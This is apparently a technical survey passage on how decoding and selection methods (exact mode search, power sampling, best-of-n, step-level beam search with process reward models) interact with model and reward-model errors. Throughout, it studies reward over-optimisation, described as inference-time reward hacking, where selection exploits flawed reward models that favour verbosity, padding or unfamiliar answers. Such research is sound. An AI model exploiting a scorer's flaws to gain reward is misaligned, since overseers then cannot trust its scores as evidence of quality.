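Other noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelt. Sampled stories contain ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none (0.9¹⁰⁰). (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) But each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no errors.

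Common adjustments to sampling reduce this second kind of noise. Low-temperature sampling, for example, shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones at each position. Such adjustments move sampling towards the mode, which helps as long as they stop well short of it.

### The most probable text of a given length

If a few bad outputs are just more probable than the good ones, excluding them should make a good output the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a given length. Long texts have low probabilities, so the search cannot discard partial texts as early, and they searched only for lengths up to 12 tokens. They ran this search only on the translation and story models.

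For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable four-token translation was "Four people died" (−9.22), and the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." (−9.60). For a story about a girl who loves the night sky and gets a telescope, the most probable ending was also empty, but the most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope.", which is exactly what the human author wrote.

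All 30 endings in a random sample from the story model were grammatical and relevant. The translations were less consistent. When the required length was too short for the source, the most probable text was often a fragment. For one sentence about a steelworks, the most probable ten-token translation was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title. Fixing the length therefore prevents empty text, but it works well only if the length suits the content. Stahlberg and Byrne's results from fixed-length searches on longer translations are consistent with this.

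For longer translations, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search with a classifier that estimated the probability that each partial text would end at the right length. They added the logarithm of this estimate to the text's log-probability. They compared this guided search with an ordinary beam search that blocked the stop token until the target length and then forced the text to end. With a beam width of five and the human reference's length as the target, the guided search found the more probable translation in 62.5% of cases and the ordinary search in 26.4%. The guided translations also scored higher on a learned metric. Forcing a text to stop often cuts it off mid-sentence, whereas the classifier raises the scores of texts that can end at the target length.

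They used a similar method to steer base LLaMA away from bad responses of any kind. Human raters preferred the guided response in 55.0% of cases and the ordinary beam search response in 30.5%. The classifier had learned from a reward model's scores, so part of this gain probably reflects a general preference for better answers.

### Whether the fault lies in the data or the model

The noise argument shows that a model can have a bad mode without being faulty, but noise may not have caused the bad modes in these models. Some of the evidence suggests that the models themselves were at fault. The story model gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, although its fine-tuning data were much cleaner than typical translation data. Yoshida and colleagues call this a definite model error and suggest that fine-tuning had not fully overwritten what the original GPT-2 had learned about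 when to stop. Alpaca's fine-tuning examples always contained full responses, but 16% of its modes were empty.

Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, argues that bad modes may follow from a model's need to handle inputs it has never seen. Training data usually contain only one continuation of a given text, so a model has to treat different contexts as similar and pool what followed them. Some of these contexts are not equivalent, so pooling them spreads probability over continuations that don't fit, and the effect accumulates over a long text. Eikema also objects to the explanation that empty training examples cause empty modes, because models can have empty modes even after developers remove those examples. No experiment has yet tested the generalisation hypothesis.

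Another explanation, which Eikema also disputes, is that bad modes reflect a property of human language. People tend to write text that is neither too predictable nor too surprising, and the most probable text may be far more predictable than that. As a rough comparison, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Eikema replies that people don't normally write empty or repetitive answers, so a model can match human writing without favouring them.

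A bad text may become the most probable one for more than one reason. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) compared the most probable sequences at successive stages of building a model and found that some were lost at every stage, in a pattern that depended heavily on the original distribution. The remedy depends on the cause, since cleaner data would not correct errors of generalisation. Whatever the cause, a bad text becomes the mode once its probability exceeds that of every individual good text.

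### From short answers to reasoning traces

None of these searches covered long mathematical traces, so applying the results to reasoning is an inference. Good traces can differ in how they name quantities, how they order steps, and whether they explain or skip a line of arithmetic. If they differ by k independent two-way choices, and all the traces are equally likely, each has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. An empty text with LLaMA-7B's typical probability, 1 in 9,000, would be more probable than any of them once k reached 14. Guanaco's typical probability for an empty text is 44 times lower, which raises the required number of choices to 19. A trace of several hundred tokens almost certainly involves more choices than that.

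The most probable text may be a bare answer with no working rather than an empty string. A 600-token trace with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸, which a bare answer could easily exceed. That answer might be right, as many of base LLaMA's one-word modes were, but it would lack the intermediate work that helps models with harder problems. Setting the output length in advance would also be harder than in translation, where the source gives some idea of how long the output should be.

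### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Favouring probable traces can nevertheless improve reasoning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, aimed to sample from the power distribution, in which the probability of a whole trace is proportional to

p(trace)^α

where p is the model's own probability. With α = 1, this is ordinary sampling. As α grows, the distribution becomes sharper, and in the limit it returns only the mode.

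Low-temperature sampling applies the same exponent to each next token separately, so its results differ from those of the power distribution. Suppose one opening leads to a single trace with probability 0.4, and another leads to two traces with probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it picks the second 84% of the time. The power distribution weights them by 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, which gives the first a 61% chance because it leads to the most probable complete trace.

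Computing the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible trace. Karan and Du approximate it as follows:

1. Extend the trace by a block of up to 192 tokens, using low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position in the trace so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Compare the old and new versions by p^α, correcting for how likely the sampler was to propose each. Always accept the new version if this ratio favours it, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
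4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

On 500 MATH problems, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, from 49.6% to 74.8%. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, which is most of the gain, and reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5%. The traces became slightly longer, averaging 679 tokens against 600 with ordinary sampling. The method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that avoids the repeated rewriting and is more than ten times faster.

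These results seem to contradict the inference about short modes, but the sampler may never get close enough to its target for the problem to appear. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that at practical budgets such samplers mostly keep the most probable candidates they happen to generate. One of them, Power-SMC, generates many traces in parallel and copies those with high weights. In a run with 64 traces, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

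To get closer to the target, Talwar and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on each trace's log-probability under the original model. In theory, the best possible result of this training is exactly the power distribution. They compared it with several searches, again on 500 MATH problems and with α = 4. The results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | Accuracy |
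|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 63.1% |
| Best-of-n by total log-probability | 62.6% |
| Best-of-n by average log-probability per token | 67.2% |
| Keeping the 4 most probable of 16 partial traces every 64 tokens | 70.0% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% |
| Training towards the power distribution | No score; outputs became far too short |

The collapse in the last row is the closest evidence here that very probable traces are too short, as expected from the counting argument. It comes from one model, and training can fail for other reasons, but Talwar and colleagues attribute it to the higher total probability of short traces. The searches probably avoided this collapse because they could only choose among traces the model had generated, and the model rarely stops immediately. Comparing partial traces after the same number of tokens may also have helped, much as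 fixing the length did in translation.

The instruction-tuned version of the same model did not collapse. Training towards the power distribution gave it the best accuracy of any method, 78.4%, against 75.4% for low-temperature sampling. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had given the model a strong prior on answer length. This explanation fits the lower rates of empty modes in Alpaca and Guanaco.

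Better samplers could bring back the problem of very short outputs. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a sharp sampler alongside a flatter one that explores more freely, and periodically proposes swapping their traces. This helps the sharp sampler reach probable traces it would otherwise miss, which for a base model might include very short ones.

Sharpening can also make a vote over final answers pick a wrong one. Suppose three correct traces have a probability of 0.15 each, one wrong trace has 0.20, and 35 other wrong traces, all with different answers, have 0.01 each. The correct answer has 45% of the probability and wins easily. With α = 4, its share rises to 49%, but the leading wrong answer rises from 20% to 51% and wins.

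Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They drew eight traces per problem and weighted them to imitate the power distribution with α = 4. This scored lower than weighting the traces equally in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nemotron-4B on a set of competition mathematics problems. A single random trace scored 21.5%, so for this model the most heavily weighted traces were apparently worse than average. Short traces may be part of the reason, as they probably were when Wang and colleagues weighted votes by raw probability, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

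Their remedy ranks the eight traces by probability and gives higher-ranked traces more weight, but stops increasing the weight near the top. This limits how far one very probable trace can outweigh the others. The method beat equal weighting in five of the nine combinations, tied in one, and lost by at most 1.0 point in the other three.

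## Best-of-n selection against an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n returns the model's highest-scoring trace unaltered, but it changes how often each kind of trace is returned. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one a person would prefer.

### How far selection moves the output

Suppose that no two traces have the same score, and let u be a trace's percentile, the probability that a random trace from the model scores no higher. Best-of-n returns this trace only if the other n − 1 draws score lower, which has a probability of about uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the trace in question. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by about

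n × uⁿ⁻¹

With n = 16, best-of-n selection makes a trace with the top reward-model score 16 times as probable as it would be in a single sample, a trace at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as probable, and a median trace about 1/2,000 as probable.

Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by at most n, which limits the damage from the rare bad outputs that exact search returns. LLaMA-7B's empty response had a typical probability of 1 in 9,000, so best-of-16 would return it at most 16 times in 9,000, even if the reward model scored it highest. Best-of-9,000 could return it 63% of the time.

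The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the selected traces. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the distance is

log n − (n − 1)/n

In natural logarithms, this is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the higher-scoring one, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The distance has a similar ceiling when the scorer only passes or fails each trace, because once nearly every selected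 trace passes, more samples change little. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are unlikely among the n draws, which is usually true of long traces with distinct scores.

The distance can be much larger when measured in the opposite direction, from the model's distribution to the selected one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 for n = 16. This measure is sensitive to outputs that selection almost eliminates, such as low-scoring traces.

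### How selection changes length

Let L be the length of a trace, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across the traces that a model writes for one question. Let z be the trace's score in standard units. If score and length are jointly normal with correlation r, then

L = μ + r × σ × z + ε

where ε is variation in length that is independent of the score. Selection acts only on z, so ε still averages zero in the chosen trace. The average of z rises from 0 to m(n), the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. On average, the chosen trace is therefore longer than a random one by

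r × σ × m(n)

For example, if reward and trace length have a correlation of 0.3, length has a standard deviation of 150 tokens, and n = 16, selection lengthens the trace by 0.3 × 150 × 1.77, or about 80 tokens, on average. A correlation of −0.3 would shorten it by the same amount.

| n | m(n) | Added length (r = 0.3, σ = 150 tokens) | Bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 46 | 0.64 |
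| 16 | 1.77 | 79 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 113 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 146 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 173 | 8.21 |

The drift slows as n grows, since m(n) grows roughly in proportion to √(2 log n). The first 16 samples add 79 tokens to the average length, and the next 9,984 add only 94 more. With n = 16, the standard deviation of individual lengths falls only from 150 to about 145 tokens, so detecting the drift requires averaging over many traces.

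A drift in length doesn't by itself show that the reward model is at fault, because a perfect scorer would also favour longer traces if correct traces for a question tend to be longer. The reward model is at fault when it treats length itself as a sign of quality. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the preferred response is longer in 80% of training pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. Both responses in an ordinary training pair address the same prompt, so the model can learn such shortcuts without using the prompt.

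Their remedy adds training pairs that include responses written for other prompts. In these pairs, a response written for the given prompt always beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie, so length and formatting predict the winner less well. The added pairs raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.61% to 84.15%.

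### Measured lengths of selected responses

*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for training language models, provides a partial check on the length formula. It reports on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The responses that the reward model chose averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. The reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. If scores and lengths were jointly normal with that correlation, the expected figure would be about 32%, so the formula's assumptions fit well here.

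The increase in length is harder to check. If the rejected figure covers all four other candidates, the chosen response was about 300 characters, or 75 to 80 tokens, longer than the average of the five. The formula gives this increase if the standard deviation of response length for each prompt is about 830 characters, which seems plausible. But *PIKA* does not report this standard deviation, and its correlation is calculated across all prompts. The formula requires the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which could be higher or lower.

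Other reward models show similar correlations between length and score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 in reward models whose training was meant to remove length bias. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

Selection can also shorten the output, sometimes indirectly. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that choose training examples by the probability a model assigns them. The selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens and the unselected ones about 15,400, even though average probability per token rose with response length. The methods apparently favoured responses with long individual steps, which were shorter overall. The paper studied selection of training data from several models, rather than best-of-n, but the same thing could happen whenever a scorer rewards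 a feature correlated with length.

### Why quality rises and then falls

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy in arithmetic fall when they sampled more than about 400 solutions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of so many responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies then selected among a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's responses to general instructions.

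The average proxy score kept rising with n, while the average gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the distance log n − (n − 1)/n, the change in gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

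The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the distance because d is the square root of the distance. Since distance grows with the logarithm of n, the score can decline very slowly as n increases. If the best n is 16, the formula gives 84% of the maximum gain at n = 100, and the gain doesn't disappear until n is about 4,200. Choosing an n somewhat above the best value therefore loses little of the gain when this formula holds.

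These are averages, and results for single questions can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so the gold score is itself an imperfect measure of quality.

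Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selecting responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Suppose that, in the worked example above, extra length helps up to 100 tokens beyond the average and hurts after that. The average selected trace would pass this point at about n = 50, but the reward model's score would not show this. Normally distributed noise in the scores, by contrast, would only reduce the gain from selection.

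Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to study the effect of training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each.

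Their theory treats the quality of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons, a fraction p of the possible responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the selected output is at most a distance K from the model's own distribution, then the gain in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the second term, more selection can't raise this ceiling. The two terms grow together if n rises in proportion to the number of comparisons. But better data raise the ceiling only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 37%.

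In the experiments, the best gold score achieved at any n grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), as predicted. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noiseless. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), so we can't tell from those results alone which form is correct. The gold score distributions that Aouad and colleagues examined were also skewed rather than normal.

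### Averaging several reward models

Combining metrics helped in translation, and averaging the scores of an ensemble of several reward models can help here too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this reduced over-optimisation, and that it worked better when the reward models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. But even separately pretrained models shared some errors, which averaging did not remove. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, selection approaches what the average reward model favours, including any bias the models share.

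If reward models share a preference for length, averaging their scores can increase padding even as it improves accuracy. Suppose each model's score is the sum of quality (standard deviation 1), half of the standardised length, and noise (standard deviation 1.2), and that quality is unrelated to length. The score's correlation with length is then 0.30. Averaging ten models with independent noise raises it to 0.42, because averaging reduces the noise but not the length preference. With n = 16 and a standard deviation of 150 tokens in trace length, selection then adds an average of 112 tokens instead of 81. The selected traces are also better on average, because the score's correlation with quality rises from 0.61 to 0.85.

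### Choosing how many samples to draw

Another approach is to stop increasing n before quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents a theorem that the average true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. Quality can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

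The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality at score percentile u is u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³, which rises, falls and rises again. Average quality is then 0.139 at n = 1, 0.148 at n = 2, 0.140 at n = 10 and 0.146 at n = 100, so it changes direction twice. Average quality does have a single peak if quality rises up to some percentile and falls beyond it, which is how over-optimisation is usually described.

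Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the peak as follows:

1. Collect a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores.
2. Convert each proxy score to a percentile.
3. Estimate how true quality varies with that percentile.
4. Find the n at which the average quality of the selected response stops rising.

As an illustration, suppose that quality at percentile u is u − 0.5u²⁰. It rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile, then falls. The average quality of the selected response is

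n/(n + 1) − 0.5 × n/(n + 20)

The true quality of the selected response is 0.48 at n = 1, peaks at 0.75 at n = 8, and falls to 0.57 at n = 100. The reward model ranks most responses correctly, but when n is large, the selected response almost always comes from the part of the ranking that is wrong.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and reversed the relation between proxy and true score among the highest-scoring responses. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

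A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. The proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 general instructions, and an established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true scores. Tuning n or λ prevented the drop in quality that some runs otherwise showed. When a proxy conflicted with the true scores throughout, the best choice was to ignore it.

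The method adds little computation, but its one-time calibration needs true scores from a source such as people or a judge too expensive for everyday use. It also isn't clear how well a setting chosen on one group of questions carries over to another. None of these tests involved long reasoning traces.

### Penalising unfamiliar traces

Instead of limiting n, a system can distrust high scores for unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses. The predictor tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar responses, and the method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score:

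adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers a wide range of reasoning problems. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K training problems. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

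| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall on GSM8K but did not eliminate it. On the other two tasks, the best method was to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar response.

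An example from GSM8K suggests why. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Of 1,000 traces, the one with the highest reward score used numbered steps but halved David's amount instead of Sarah's, so it gave the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100. It also left out the required answer format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model treated verbosity as a sign of quality.

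Part of the improvement probably comes from formatting. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is so low that many of the selected responses may have had no answer in the expected form. A penalty on unfamiliar text would help exclude those responses. The penalty could also exclude a correct solution that takes an unusual approach.

Caution requires training the predictor on prompts and sampled responses, but it needs no human labels. During selection, it adds two network evaluations per candidate, which can run in parallel with the reward model. Full-sized predictors reproduced the reward model's features more closely than lightweight ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses well.

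### Easy questions and rare wrong answers

A reward model can also reduce accuracy at small n if majority voting would have found the right answer. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with majority voting on MATH-500, using four language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and four reward models. With ten samples per problem, best-of-n usually beat voting by less than 5 points. For the smallest language model, Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-n was less accurate than voting regardless of which reward model it used.

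With 32 samples, voting was more accurate on the problems that were easiest for the language model, and best-of-n was more accurate on the hardest. If 30 of the 32 traces are right, voting can't fail, but best-of-n fails if the reward model gives one of the two wrong traces the highest score. If only four are right and ten share the same wrong answer, voting fails, but best-of-n can still succeed.

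As the number of samples grew, the selected answer switched from right to wrong more often, and reward models caused more of these switches than voting did. For most problems, the highest-scoring wrong trace had an answer that appeared fewer than five times among the samples. This alone doesn't show that reward models favour rare answers, because where wrong answers are varied, most wrong traces have rare answers anyway. But raising the sampling temperature, which makes the traces more varied, steadily reduced the accuracy of best-of-n, while voting remained stable except at high temperatures. This is further evidence that reward models favour rare answers. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models misjudge traces with rare answers because their training pairs contain few of them.

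Their remedy, CRISP, combines voting with reward scores over several rounds:

1. Sample a batch of complete solutions and group them by final answer.
2. If all the solutions agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, normalise the reward scores and add them up within each group, as in weighted voting.
4. Take opening steps from high-scoring solutions in the leading groups, and generate the next batch from these openings.
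5. Repeat until the solutions agree or the rounds run out, then return the answer from the leading group.

Adding up the scores makes it harder for one rare trace to determine the answer, and stopping early means that the vote decides easy questions. Reusing openings reduces variety, and later solutions can repeat a mistake made in the opening. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
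|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-n, outcome reward model | 65% | 47% |
| Best-of-n, process reward model | 61% | 62% |
| Weighted voting, process reward model | 60% | 62% |
| CRISP, outcome reward model | 70% | 49% |
| CRISP, process reward model | 76% | 67% |

Weighted voting alone did no better than best-of-n with the same process reward model, so much of CRISP's gain probably comes from the repeated rounds and the reused openings. The scorer still matters, because CRISP with the outcome reward model was 8 points less accurate than a simple vote on Llama-3.1-8B.

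CRISP used about as many tokens as best-of-n on MATH-500 (11,535 against 11,550) and far fewer on GSM8K (3,499 against 6,340), where it could often stop early. But its rounds run one after another, so it took about 55% longer than best-of-n on MATH-500 and 59% longer on GSM8K.

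## Step-by-step search that shortens or pads mathematical solutions

In step-level search, the model continues from the steps kept after each round of scoring, so a slight bias in the scorer can build up over a solution. Suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of ending its solution after each step, which gives an average of 10 steps. If selection raises that probability to 0.2 at every step, the average falls to 5 steps, and if selection lowers it to 0.05, the average rises to 20.

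### PRM-guided search on MATH

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared best-of-n with beam search and lookahead search on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model. They first trained a process reward model (PRM) on the step labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, but even best-of-n could easily exploit it. They suspected this was because GPT-4, rather than PaLM 2-S*, had written the labelled solutions. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2-S*'s own solutions, using 16 completions from each step to set the training targets.

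The budget was the number of solutions generated per problem, from 4 to 256. One version of beam search sampled four continuations of every surviving step, so with a budget of 256 it kept the best 64 candidates in each round. Another version kept 16 candidates and sampled 16 continuations of each. Lookahead search looked one or three steps ahead. Snell and colleagues counted these extra steps toward the budget, so looking three steps ahead allowed only a quarter as many candidates. Every method, including best-of-n, chose its final answer by weighted vote.

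With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it was often less accurate. Lookahead search generally did worst for a given budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra computation it needs and partly to it being a powerful optimiser, which makes it better at exploiting the PRM's errors. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because lookahead search also had fewer candidates to choose from.

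The results depended heavily on difficulty. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest problems.

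Selecting steps helps most when a solution needs several good choices in a row. Suppose a problem requires four choices, and the model makes each one correctly a third of the time. One complete solution in 81 is correct on average, so eight independent solutions include a correct one about 9% of the time. If a search instead samples eight candidates for each choice, and the PRM always selects a correct candidate when there is one, the search succeeds about 85% of the time.

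Easy problems leave less room for improvement, because a vote over independent solutions is usually right already. Snell and colleagues suggest that more selection on these problems mainly amplifies features that the PRM wrongly rewards. Beam search can also keep mostly continuations of a single overrated opening, so the solutions in the final vote are less independent.

Snell and colleagues chose the search settings separately for each level of difficulty. With 16 solutions per problem, this did about as well as best-of-n with 64. The comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

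### Repeated endings and solutions of one or two steps

Snell and colleagues found that heavy search produced some solutions that ended with repetitive steps adding almost nothing, and others that were too short, with only one or two steps.

One of their examples of padding comes from a problem about invented units: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? Beam search produced these steps:

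| Step | PRM score |
|---|---|
| Converts 1 dap to 1.75 yaps | 0.21 |
| Converts 1 yap to 0.6 baps | 0.32 |
| Announces that it can now substitute these values | 0.31 |
| Converts 42 baps to 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| Converts 70 yaps to 40 daps | 0.87 |
| Gives the answer as 40 | 0.92 |
| Declares that it is done | 0.91 |
| Declares that this is the final answer | 0.90 |
| Blank step | 0.91 |
| Restates that 40 daps equal 42 baps | 0.90 |
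| Declares again that it is done | 0.91 |

The answer is correct, so the padding only wasted computation. Another solution, which evaluated 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361, also reached the correct answer, 1600, and then restated it several times, with scores between 0.91 and 0.95.

This PRM estimates the chance that the model will finish with the right answer. Once a solution has given its answer, adding a statement that it is done doesn't change that chance, so it shouldn't lower the score. The score doesn't penalise extra steps either, so a solution that repeats itself can stay in the search until the model happens to stop or the search reaches its limit of 40 rounds.

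The very short solutions may have a related cause. In the example above, the score starts at 0.21 and only rises above 0.9 when the solution gives its answer. Beam search compares candidates after the same number of steps, so a solution that guesses an answer in its first step is compared with careful openings that score about 0.2. If the PRM mistakenly gave a wrong guess 0.3 instead of a score near zero, the search would rank that guess above the careful opening. A larger budget produces more guesses, and so more chances for this error. Snell and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

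If this explanation is right, search would favor short solutions because an early answer can immediately get the kind of score that a careful solution gets only at the end. This differs from machine translation, where search favored short outputs because every added token lowered the score.

Search can also keep irrelevant steps when all the candidates score badly. In a problem about the sum of a geometric sequence, one solution included the claim that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The claim is irrelevant and also false, since 255/512 is 0.498046875. The PRM scored it 0.10, almost the same as the 0.11 for the step before it. When scores are this low and close together, small errors can decide which step the search keeps.

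### How step scores become a score for the solution

Choosing between finished solutions usually requires a rule that combines each solution's step scores into one number, and the choice of rule can determine whether the shorter or longer solution wins. The table compares a three-step solution whose steps each score 0.90 with an eight-step solution whose steps each score 0.95. The last column shows how adding a fourth step scoring 0.97 affects the three-step solution's score.

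| Rule | Three steps at 0.90 | Eight steps at 0.95 | Three-step solution with an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The product rule favours the shorter solution, even though each of its steps has a lower score, while all the other rules favour the longer one. Adding a good but unnecessary step lowers the product, leaves the minimum unchanged, and raises the mean and the last score. Padding can therefore raise a solution's score under the mean or last-score rule, as long as the PRM gives high scores to easy steps.

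The minimum favours the longer solution here only because all of its steps score higher. When steps are similar in quality, it tends to favour shorter solutions, because each extra step is another chance of a low score. If step scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the lowest score averages 0.85 over three steps and 0.82 over eight, while the mean averages 0.90 in both cases.

The product rule penalises solutions for having more steps, regardless of how many tokens the steps contain. If each step scores 0.95, writing the same work as four long steps instead of eight short ones raises the product from 0.66 to 0.81. Line breaks often mark the boundaries between steps, so a change in layout can change the score. Taking the geometric mean of the step scores removes this effect, much as length normalisation does in translation, but it also rewards padding with high-scoring steps.

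The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. Multiplying makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct. If each score already estimates eventual success, multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In the daps problem, the product of the first six scores is 0.01, although the PRM's estimate after the sixth step is 0.92. Under the product rule, a one-step guess with a score of 0.3 would rank above this correct solution. The mean can instead reward padding. In the same solution, it rises from 0.54 after six steps to 0.66 after three more that contain no mathematics.

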